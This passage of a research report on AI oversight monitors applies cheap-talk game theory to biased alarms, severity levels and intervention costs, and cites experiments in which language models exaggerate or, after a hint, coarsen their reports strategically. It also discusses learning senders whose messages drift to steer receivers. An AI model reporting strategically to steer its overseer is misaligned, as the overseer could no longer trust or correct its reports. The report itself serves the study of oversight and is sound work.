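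Disclosure can also distort how the overseer reads silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers experts who sometimes have no information and say nothing. A decision-maker who knows that the expert has an upward bias takes silence as a sign that the expert is hiding a low value. If the expert simply didn't know, this takes her further from the right decision than a neutral reading would have. Similarly, if a monitor known to be alarm-prone raises no alarm because it failed to load a session's logs, the overseer could mistake its silence for strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

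These results don't show that overseers should generally avoid learning a monitor's bias. Chung and Harbaugh, who tested the theory on people, concluded that transparency about an expert's incentives can improve communication, though it need not produce unbiased advice. In the worked example, the harm comes from the monitor's reaction to what the overseer knows. If she measured its bias without its finding out, it would keep reporting as before, and she could interpret each report correctly. From the alarm-prone type, "mild" would mean an average of 0.1 and "serious" 0.6, and her remaining variance would fall further, from 0.058 to 0.043. She would lose that advantage once the monitor, or whoever trains it, noticed from her responses that she knew.

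## What is lost when the monitor can only flag or stay silent?

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the overseer can choose a response of any strength. Many overseers can only investigate a case or leave it alone, and many monitors can only flag it or stay silent. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) analyses decisions of this kind, such as a head office's decision to approve or reject a project on the advice of a manager who stands to gain from approval. With two options, the overseer can't compensate for a bias by responding a little less strongly, so she can only follow the flags or ignore them.

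### Two thresholds

Suppose the monitor knows the probability p that a session is harmful, and the overseer sees only whether it raises a flag. Her cost threshold is t and the monitor's is m. If we choose units in which a false alarm and a miss together cost her 1, a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. By investigating a session instead of ignoring it, she gains on average

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

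Suppose the monitor's threshold is 0.2, the overseer's is 0.5, and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the overseer could see p, she would investigate the half of sessions where it is above 0.5. The average p in those sessions is 0.75, so she would gain an average of 0.25 on each, or 0.125 per session overall. Without reports she gains nothing, whether she investigates every session or none, so a monitor can be worth at most 0.125 per session to her.

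This monitor flags every session above 0.2. The flagged sessions have an average probability of 0.6, which is above the overseer's threshold, so she does best to follow every flag. She gains an average of 0.1 on 80 per cent of sessions, or 0.08 overall. She loses the other 0.045 of potential value by investigating sessions between 0.2 and 0.5, which she would leave alone if she knew their probabilities. These make up 30 per cent of all sessions, and she loses an average of 0.15 on each. The monitor's bias therefore reduces its potential value by 36 per cent.

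Even an overseer who works all of this out cannot avoid the loss, because she knows that three in eight flags are for sessions she would rather skip, but not which ones. Following a flag gains her 0.1 on average, so ignoring some at random would make things worse. In the earlier coding example, about four in five of the alarm-prone monitor's flags fell between the two thresholds.

A strategic monitor with the same threshold would raise the same flags, because those flags lead to the investigations it prefers. As Garfagnini and colleagues point out, following such advice has the same result as letting the adviser decide. In the Crawford–Sobel model, the overseer's responses are right on average, but here she investigates 80 per cent of sessions when she would like to investigate 50 per cent.

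### When the overseer ignores every flag

The overseer follows the flags only if the average probability of harm among flagged sessions is above her threshold. When all probabilities are equally common, that average is (1 + m)/2, which is 0.6 for this monitor. If her threshold is 0.7, she would lose 0.1 on the average flag, so she investigates nothing, including sessions that the monitor rates as almost certainly harmful.

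The table shows what the same monitor is worth to overseers with different thresholds. Each value is the gain over the best the overseer could do without reports, which is to investigate everything if her threshold is 0.3 and nothing if it is 0.5 or higher.

| Overseer's threshold | What she investigates | Value of exact probabilities | Value of flags | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Flagged sessions | 0.045 | 0.040 | 11% |
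| 0.5 | Flagged sessions | 0.125 | 0.080 | 36% |
| 0.55 | Flagged sessions | 0.101 | 0.040 | 60% |
| 0.7 | Nothing | 0.045 | 0 | 100% |

The value of the flags falls gradually to zero as the threshold rises to 0.6, but the overseer goes from investigating 80 per cent of sessions just below 0.6 to investigating none just above it. A small increase in the burden of reviewing false alarms could therefore lead her to abandon the monitor.

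A strategic monitor also does badly when the overseer ignores it. Garfagnini and colleagues show that an adviser too biased to be followed would gain by binding itself to a stricter rule, one just strict enough for the other party to follow its advice. If the overseer's threshold is 0.7, this monitor would have to raise its own threshold to 0.4, so that the cases it flags average 0.7. Judged by its own preferences, it would keep 94 per cent of what it could get if it controlled the investigations itself. The overseer would be no better off than if she ignored the flags. A monitor that can't bind itself would return to flagging everything above 0.2 as soon as the overseer started to follow its flags.

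Flags can also fail when the two sides agree about how bad each outcome would be. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a shelf bracket about to give way, which its operator can't see. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30 per cent, and would step in only above 34 per cent. If she doesn't treat a request for help as evidence of danger, she will let the robot continue. The robot expects this, and asking carries a penalty, so it goes ahead without asking and topples the stack.

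This failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. Tong shows that it can also fade over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from accidents or from requests the robot makes even though it expects her to ignore them. Better understanding can't solve the problem for an overseer with a threshold of 0.7, because she already interprets the flags correctly.

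### A reticent monitor

A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 has the opposite bias. An overseer with a threshold of 0.5 investigates the sessions it flags, which average 0.9, and ignores the silent ones, which average 0.4. She misses the sessions between 0.5 and 0.8, which is again a loss of 0.045. If her threshold is 0.3, the average silent session is worth investigating, so she investigates everything and the monitor is useless to her.

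That outcome is less likely when harm is rare. In the coding example, about 0.03 per cent of the sessions the reticent monitor did not flag were harmful. An overseer would investigate them all only if she considered a miss about 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and in that case she would probably restrict the agents instead. When harm is rare, most overseers investigate little unless something prompts them, so they are more likely to ignore an alarm-prone monitor than to override a reticent one.

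In both cases the overseer can rely on a report that goes against the monitor's bias. If an alarm-prone monitor stays silent, the probability is below its threshold and therefore below the overseer's. If a reticent monitor raises a flag, the probability is above both thresholds. Building on work by Calvert, Myers (1998) similarly argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased foreign policy adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. Silence from an alarm-prone monitor is most useful to an overseer who would otherwise investigate everything. In the equivalent case, Garfagnini and colleagues find that an adviser's recommendations always carry information, however biased the adviser is.

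### Fixing the threshold

The overseer loses the same 0.045 whether the monitor flagging above 0.2 is fixed or strategic, but she can recover the loss only with the fixed one. She can have it report its probabilities and investigate the sessions above 0.5, or have its threshold raised to 0.5. A strategic monitor asked for probabilities would give every session above 0.2 a number high enough to trigger an investigation. If told to flag only above 0.5, it would still serve its own aims best by flagging above 0.2, unless doing so brought some penalty.

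Language models have their own thresholds for escalating, and developers can move them. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then decide whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its predictions was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, so it mostly acted even when it was little better than a coin toss. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100 per cent, so they would usually escalate even a prediction that was sure to be right. The size of a model did not predict its threshold.

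They then told models that acting on a wrong prediction is four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate whenever accuracy is below 75 per cent. With this instruction alone, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without it. When also allowed to reason, it reached 79 per cent, and GPT-5-mini rose from 65 to 87 per cent. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to weigh wrong predictions against escalations raised it to 100 per cent, even on a type of prediction left out of the training.

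The test was made easier by including the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up its own figure and fell to about 84 per cent. The models were also judging their own predictions rather than another system's conduct, and had no stake in whether a person took over. The results therefore suggest that a fixed threshold can be corrected, but provide little evidence about one that a model sets strategically.

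Setting the threshold precisely also takes labelled cases. For one benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases to set it with. The formula requires 59 for a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent and 29 for a budget of 10 per cent. Gao had too few for either, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Severity levels

Many monitors grade their alarms by severity, including the monitor of OpenAI's internal agents. With a fixed monitor, severity levels help even an overseer whose only choice is whether to investigate. If 0.5 is the boundary between two levels, she can recover the whole loss by investigating every alarm in the higher level or above.

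With a strategic monitor, extra levels don't help an overseer who has only two responses and no evidence of her own. Suppose there are five levels, and the monitor favours investigating every session above 0.2. It will put all of those sessions in the levels she investigates, whether those are the top two or only the top one. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*. When the receiver has two possible actions, the equilibrium that is best for the sender needs at most two messages. Either the sender recommends the action it prefers in each case and the receiver obeys, or the messages convey nothing.

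Severity levels become useful when the overseer can respond differently to each. Suppose she can also take a quick look at a session, which wastes a quarter as much effort as a full investigation if the session is harmless and prevents three quarters of the damage if it is harmful. If her threshold is 0.5, meaning she weighs false alarms and misses equally, she wants a quick look when the probability of harm is between 0.25 and 0.75 and a full investigation above that. For a monitor with a threshold of 0.3, the best cutoffs are 0.125 and 0.56. If it grades sessions by those cutoffs, the probability of harm averages 0.34 for "minor" reports and 0.78 for "severe" ones, so she is willing to take a quick look at sessions reported as minor and fully investigate those reported as severe. Her average loss per session is then 0.013 higher than if the monitor reported exact probabilities, compared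 with 0.020 higher with flags alone.

Even then the disagreement can't be too large. A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 prefers a full investigation from 0.43 upward, so its "severe" reports would average only 0.71. She would give those only a quick look, as she does the "minor" ones, and the monitor would have no reason to distinguish between the two.

The overseer's own evidence can substitute for a third response. If she sometimes knows that an agent had access to sensitive systems, she might investigate a "minor" report about that agent and ignore the same report about another agent. Garfagnini and colleagues show that when the receiver has independent evidence, an adviser can credibly use three or more messages even though the final decision is still yes or no. In their main example, this is possible however large the adviser's bias is.

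A warning system with several levels can therefore look informative but change very little. In 2002, the US government introduced a five-level, colour-coded terrorism warning system. The Department of Homeland Security sent the warnings to states, companies and the public, but supplied protective measures only for federal departments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The congressional audit office, GAO (2004), recommended adding guidance on how to respond. Federal agencies had such guidance, but those that answered a GAO questionnaire said they needed few extra measures when the level rose to orange, because their security was already high.

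At OpenAI, moderate alerts go to human reviewers. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report, adds that the company eventually wants to block actions before agents carry them out. Blocking would give it a second, much stronger response to tie to a severity level.

### When a correct alarm is not worth acting on

So far, this report has assumed that investigating a harmful case always prevents the harm. In practice, an alarm may come too late, or the available response may not help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this problem in robot control, using AI models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. They worked in a simulator that can restore any saved moment of a run, so they could try different responses from exactly the same state. They ran 128,340 of these continuations and compared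 the outcomes of acting on monitors' alarms with those of never intervening.

The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but no monitor did better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons on cost. The comparisons overlap, so these counts only describe the pattern, but the costs explain it. In the main response studied, an alarm stops the robot and resets the task. If a reset costs 1 unit, a typical successful run costs 0.1 and a run that times out costs about 0.23. Stopping a doomed run therefore saves at most 0.23, while stopping a good one wastes about 1.3 on a reset and a new attempt. Even an alarm at the very start has to be right about 85 per cent of the time to be worth following.

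One of the monitors counts the steps since the robot's arm last moved noticeably. For one of the two main robot models, it caught 88 per cent of failures, and the published error rates imply that about two in three of its alarms were right. That record would be excellent for most of the monitors described earlier, but this one's alarms on failing runs came on average at step 133 of 220, when there was little time left to save. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if about 93 per cent of them were right. Instead, it added the equivalent of 0.08 resets to each completed task. The overseer would have done better to ignore this monitor, just as the overseer with a threshold of 0.7 ignores flags that average 0.6.

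Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also let the same alarms trigger a short scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, pulls back, in some cases releases its grip, and then continues. This cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still gave no reliable advantage over never intervening. They also tried choosing each monitor's threshold to minimise cost. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the monitor raised no alarms in the test at the chosen threshold.

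Acting on alarms sometimes helped when failures were more common. With a deliberately weakened robot model, acting on one type of monitor's alarms beat never intervening in three of six evaluations. The harm caused by a miss matters just as much. Every failure in the study was a run that timed out, so a miss wasted only time. An overseer worried about sabotage or leaked data has far more to lose from a miss, and could reasonably act on much less reliable alarms.

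Studies of language-model agents find the same gap between predicting failure and preventing it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, estimate that even perfect prediction would raise success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can derail work that was going well. An alarm may also not show which response would help. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined predictors that read a coding agent's work in progress. A retry can fix a run that failed by chance, but seldom one where the task is beyond the model. The predictors mostly detected task difficulty and model ability, so their alarms tended to mark the failures that a retry was least likely to fix.

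A better-calibrated probability of failure doesn't solve this. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' attempts at simulated household tasks and tried each possible response from the same point. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, the best choice was to hand over to an expert in 46 per cent and to give up in 48 per cent. Both kinds of case were mixed together across the range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. When they trained the same predictor to estimate the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure, the average shortfall from the best possible choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

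On 300 new tasks, they then tested a controller trained on the results of interventions. A stronger model took over when the controller called for it, which happened in 35 per cent of tasks, and the agents succeeded in 45 per cent. When the stronger model instead took over whenever failure looked likely, it did so in 48 per cent of tasks, and the agents succeeded in 37 per cent. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. An overseer with a fixed monitor may therefore do better to ask it which response would help than how likely harm is. A strategic monitor's answer would still reflect its own view of how bad each outcome would be.

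## Do language models and people report as the theory predicts?

Language models and people mostly don't report as the theory predicts. When researchers give them a known reason to exaggerate, their reports usually carry more information than the most informative Crawford–Sobel equilibrium allows. A receiver can remove much of the exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount, but that isn't enough to correct the reports of simple learning programs that train on the results of their own messages.

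### Language models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the sender's part in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt gave the true value, between 0 and 1, to six decimal places, explained what the receiver wanted, and asked for one short message. It also told the model how far above the truth it should want the receiver's response to be. This bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one said that accurate and honest communication was important.

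The original plan covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Hasani Balyani and colleagues later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 messages, including those from some follow-up tests. They left Llama out of the averages because it broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

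The receiver was a statistical program trained on a model's other messages to learn how the model's words related to the true values. The table shows how much the messages revealed about the true values, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a message always identifies which twentieth of the range the true value is in).

| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium | Ratio |
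|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 4.5 |

A larger bias made the models' messages less informative, as the theory predicts, but the decline was far smaller than predicted. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias rather than naming a broad interval. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they reported a true value of 0.30 as 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty.

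The models did not exaggerate more to offset the receiver's subtraction of their bias, so exaggerating gained them nothing. At a bias of 0.12, their typical loss was 0.016, close to the 0.014 a sender loses when the receiver learns the exact truth.

The models would have done worse by following the theory, since the sender's loss in the best equilibrium is 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that the experiment can't show what the models would do if being vague benefited them.

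### Models that can find the equilibrium

The models may have been open only because they couldn't work out a more strategic way to report. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium divides the scale into, but not where the boundaries lie. With a bias of 0.12, a model that worked out the boundary would report only which of two intervals contained the value, 0 to 0.26 or 0.26 to 1.

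Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent. The four older models, none of which is a reasoning model, almost never did. At a bias of 0.01, the hint reduced the information in the reasoning models' messages to between 0.52 and 0.57, almost exactly the equilibrium level.

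The models may have remembered the formula for the boundaries, which is standard and probably appears in their training data. Or they may have produced a plausible set of intervals for whatever number the prompt gave. To check the second possibility, Hasani Balyani and colleagues repeated the test with a number two higher than the true one, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, so it was not just following the prompt. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9".

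Most of the reasoning models also identified the conflict of interest. When asked outside the game which response each side would prefer, they answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases, compared with 39 of 60 for the older models. But without the hint, none of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium strategy at any bias.

A short hint made several models' reports much coarser, even though this usually increased the models' own losses. A vendor's instructions or further training might have the same effect. An overseer therefore can't assume that a monitor is incapable of strategic vagueness just because it reports openly.

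### A decoding error

The first analysis of the hint experiment gave the opposite result because the program misread the messages. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the true values. That works if every message is a bare number. But after the hint, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The program treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale.

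With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of an equilibrium interval in 80 per cent of its messages. The program still detected only two groups of values and gave an information score of 0.17. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then used a separate rule for each message format. They read a stated interval as its midpoint, and a label as the average true value of the cases that received it. With these rules, the same messages produced six groups and a score of 0.54.

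They found two similar problems. The original method for counting groups penalised extra groups so heavily that it could never find more than two. Another program converted each message into a numerical summary of its meaning. It couldn't recover the size of a written number, so it classed the models' almost fully revealing reports as near-babbling.

All three faults made informative reports look vague. An overseer who reads her monitor's reports through similar software could conclude that the monitor is being evasive and start ignoring it, even though her own software is losing the information. The program's internal checks would not have revealed the error, because its results were consistent with each other. Hasani Balyani and colleagues confirmed the error by extracting the intervals directly from the text and comparing them with the theoretical ones, without any statistical fitting.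 An overseer can also read a sample of the raw reports, and can require the monitor to use one format instead of mixing probabilities, ranges and severity labels.

### People in the laboratory

People also reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a simplified version of the game for money. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the sender's number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed amount that both knew. No two people played each other twice, so nobody could build a reputation. After each round, both players saw the true number.

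Cai and Wang measured information by correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The table covers 1,110 exchanges in their main sessions.

| Gap | True number and message: predicted | Observed | True number and receiver's choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
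| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

With a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, but the students' messages were still informative. Some senders added the gap to the true number, as the language models did. Of the 80 messages of "5", 35 came from senders who had seen a 1. More than half of all messages were "9", the highest number available.

The receivers allowed for exaggeration, but not enough to make full use of this information. Those who read a "9" chose 6.6 on average, though the true number behind these messages averaged 6.0. Those who read a "5" chose 4.3, when the true average was 3.3. Receivers earned an average of 65.8 points per round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message and always choosing 5. In two further sessions with milder penalties for large errors, they earned about as much as they would have by ignoring the messages. The messages were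 also more informative than predicted with gaps of 1.2 and 2, but the receivers' choices followed the true number less closely.

Later experiments have found much the same. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of research support the prediction that people reveal less as their interests diverge. The research offers little or no support for the predicted intervals, and senders usually just add something to the true value instead.

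The evidence is less clear on whether this exaggeration stays the same as people gain experience. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds with a gap of 4. But Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, studied two competing senders whose biases were private, and found that exaggeration increased over time and communication broke down. An overseer with several monitors of unknown bias is arguably closer to the second case.

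### Why people reveal so much

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. At the lowest step, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. At the next step, senders state the choice they want and receivers subtract the gap, and so on. Cai and Wang could place about three quarters of their subjects at one of these steps. By the same classification, the language models were one step above truth-telling.

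If limited reasoning is the cause, people should play closer to equilibrium in an easier game. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, found that they did when it reduced the number of possible true values from five to three, though they still revealed more than the theory predicts. If this explanation is right, more capable monitors might become harder to correct.

Another explanation is that people dislike lying. In their survey of experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) call over-communication "a persistent theme". They explain that when false reports carry a penalty, like the one discussed earlier, and the scale has no upper limit, every sender exaggerates, but different true values still produce different messages. A sophisticated receiver can then recover the truth, while a naive one is misled. If a similar reluctance to lie explains the openness of language models,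 it could persist as their reasoning improves.

The hint experiment doesn't settle which explanation fits the models better. The models that switched to intervals gave less informative reports, but an interval that contains the true value isn't false, so even models with a strong aversion to lying could have switched.

### Senders trained on the results of their messages

In both sets of experiments, the senders knew their bias, but no one had trained the language models on how receivers responded to their reports. Researchers have studied that kind of training in much simpler programs, which keep a table of how well each message has worked for each true value and gradually send the messages that have worked best more often.

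In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let one program learn to send messages about a true value, which had six possibilities, while another learned to respond. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Most simulations ended in or very near an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the messages carried about as much information as in the best or second-best equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

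When the bias was small, the programs were less informative than they could have been. The true values were 0.2 apart, so full truthfulness was an equilibrium for any bias below 0.1, but the programs reached it only when the bias was almost zero. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

In one variation, which made low values more common, the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender gained. This is worrying for overseers, because harmless sessions are likewise more common than harmful ones. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses. The result may therefore be an artifact of their setup.

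In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a setting closer to that of an overseer who keeps correcting her monitor. Their receiver always knows how the sender is currently reporting and responds as well as possible. They proved that a sender learning under these conditions never settles into an equilibrium unless its bias is very small.

In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender grouped the highest true values under shared messages. Below a cut-off, the messages identified the true value almost exactly, but their meanings kept changing. The sender learned to describe each value with the message for a higher one, because that brought a stronger response. The receiver adjusted, and the sender moved up again. Eventually the sender stopped using the lowest message except in occasional experiments, so that message no longer indicated a low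 value. The sender then began using it for values near the middle, and the cycle continued.

The sender and receiver both did better than in the best equilibrium, so constant exaggeration doesn't have to destroy information. But the receiver benefited only because it always knew what the messages currently meant. An overseer who measures her monitor's bias every few months would be using an out-of-date correction. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a sender facing a slow receiver would overshoot, and that communication might collapse into babbling. Even in the favourable case, the receiver can't tell the highest values apart, which for a monitor are the most serious sessions.

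Learning caused some distortion even when the sender had no bias. Because the sender occasionally tried random messages, the receiver treated every message with some caution, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate. The effect was small, and the messages still achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit. But it means that a monitor that shares its overseer's aims could still learn to exaggerate if she discounts its reports, even for good reasons.

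### From stated biases to real monitors

If a real monitor behaved like the language models in these one-shot tests, an overseer could correct most of its bias by subtraction. But the tests gave each model the exact true value. A real monitor has to judge how serious a session is from a long log, so its scores will contain errors as well as bias. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the overseer needs about 400 cases of known seriousness to estimate a constant bias to within 0.02. She needs more if the bias differs between kinds of misbehaviour.

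The prompts also stated the bias as a number, which makes it easy to add to a score. A monitor that acquired its bias in training may have no such number. It might exaggerate more for some sessions than for others, or leave out evidence instead of raising a score. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested only biases that the model had been told about, and did not use real transcripts.

The models also did not face a receiver who reacted to their reports. Researchers could extend the experiment simply by telling a model that the overseer subtracts 0.12 from every report, then checking whether it reports 0.54 instead of 0.42 when the true value is 0.30. If it still reported 0.42, that would be better evidence that the overseer can rely on a fixed correction. Stronger models have come out since this experiment, and researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve.

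The effect of training a language model against an overseer who corrects is harder to judge from these results. The programs that learned to keep shifting their messages were tables of numbers, with no knowledge of language and no training in honesty. A language model's existing habits might slow or prevent the same process. But the programs had to discover by trial and error that a higher report brings a stronger response, and a capable language model could work that out from a description of how the overseer uses its scores.

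## Can the people who receive alarms make the correction?

An overseer who knows that 1 flag in 54 is real should follow up every flag if that rate is high enough to make following up worthwhile, and none if it isn't. Most people instead follow up only some. In Cai and Wang's laboratory game, receivers knew exactly how far senders wanted to shift their decisions but still corrected too little. Hospitals, carmakers and navies have long used automated warnings, so there is plenty of evidence on how people treat alarms they know are unreliable.

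### Alert fatigue in medicine

Software in hospitals and clinics warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous and reminds them of recommended care. Doctors dismiss, or *override*, most of these messages, and the usual explanation is *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that the term covers two ideas. One is overload, where people receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where people respond to a new alert but gradually stop noticing it. Sending fewer useless alerts would relieve overload, and retiring old alerts or changing how they look would address desensitisation.

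They tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time the software issued about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year, and accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

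Ancker and colleagues had over a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so they used repeats as a proxy for useless alerts. A repeat was an alert that the clinician had already seen about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

The results for reminders are consistent with alert overload. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits, so workload alone does not explain the decline. The pattern for drug warnings was similar but weaker, because acceptance was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

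A 30 per cent drop in acceptance is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the number clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them acts on 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14 per cent and the number acted on to 0.56. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians. One odd result suggests that something else also affected acceptance. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients were taking many drugs and had more complex illnesses.

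Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation when they followed six new reminders month by month. Only one, about flu vaccination for older patients, showed an early peak and then a decline, and many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. In an earlier study that the paper cites, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

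If overload is the main problem, an overseer who raises the threshold of an alarm-prone monitor saves reviewers time and may help them pay more attention to the remaining flags. The improvement in attention is harder to demonstrate. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after staff retired irrelevant alerts. But the rate would have fallen even if pharmacists had paid no more attention to the remaining alerts, because the retired alerts were the ones they had most reason to override.

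### What an override rate means

High override rates are normal in medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46 to 96 per cent. Those figures alone don't show that anyone has stopped paying attention. In the coding example, a reviewer who read every flagged session and judged each one correctly would dismiss 98 per cent of the flags, only two percentage points fewer than a reviewer who dismissed them all unread.

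In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors used patients' records and published guidelines to judge whether each override was appropriate. They approved between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides, depending on the study. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode 77 per cent of allergy warnings and 78 per cent of recommendations about kidney function. The reviewers approved 92 per cent of the allergy overrides but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. From the override rates alone, the two kinds of alert would have seemed to work equally well.

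Doctors often override an allergy warning because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, which the software may not take into account. But some overrides are inappropriate, and all five studies that looked for harm from these reported more adverse drug events. An overseer would have to recheck a sample of the flags her reviewers dismissed to learn whether they dismissed them correctly or out of fatigue.

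Some doctors seem to weigh the stakes when deciding whether to follow an alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul overrode 64 per cent of about 103,000 alerts. They overrode 57 per cent for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least ill. This pattern would appear if doctors accepted alerts on weaker evidence for sicker patients, because a missed danger is worse for them, but the alerts may also have been more accurate in those cases. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than trainees did, contrary to the common belief that experienced doctors ignore alerts because they already know the information in them.

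### Responding as often as alarms prove true

In a laboratory, researchers can set how often an alarm is true, which they can't do with hospital records. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The rest responded to every alarm or to none.

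Psychologists call the majority's habit *probability matching*. It lowers accuracy, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose three quarters of alarms are real and a person cannot tell which. They will be right 75 per cent of the time if they treat every alarm as real, but only 62.5 per cent of the time if they treat a random three quarters of them as real (0.75² + 0.25²).

The waste is much greater when most alarms are false. In the coding example, the alarm-prone monitor raises 5,090 flags. If the overseer with the 99-to-1 weighting follows them all, her loss is equivalent to 5,490 false alarms. If she matched, she would investigate about 95 flags and find about two harmful sessions. Her loss would be about 9,800, hardly better than the 9,900 she would lose without a monitor. Real reviewers would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious flags, so the harm from matching depends on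 how much they can learn from a flag beyond the fact that it was raised.

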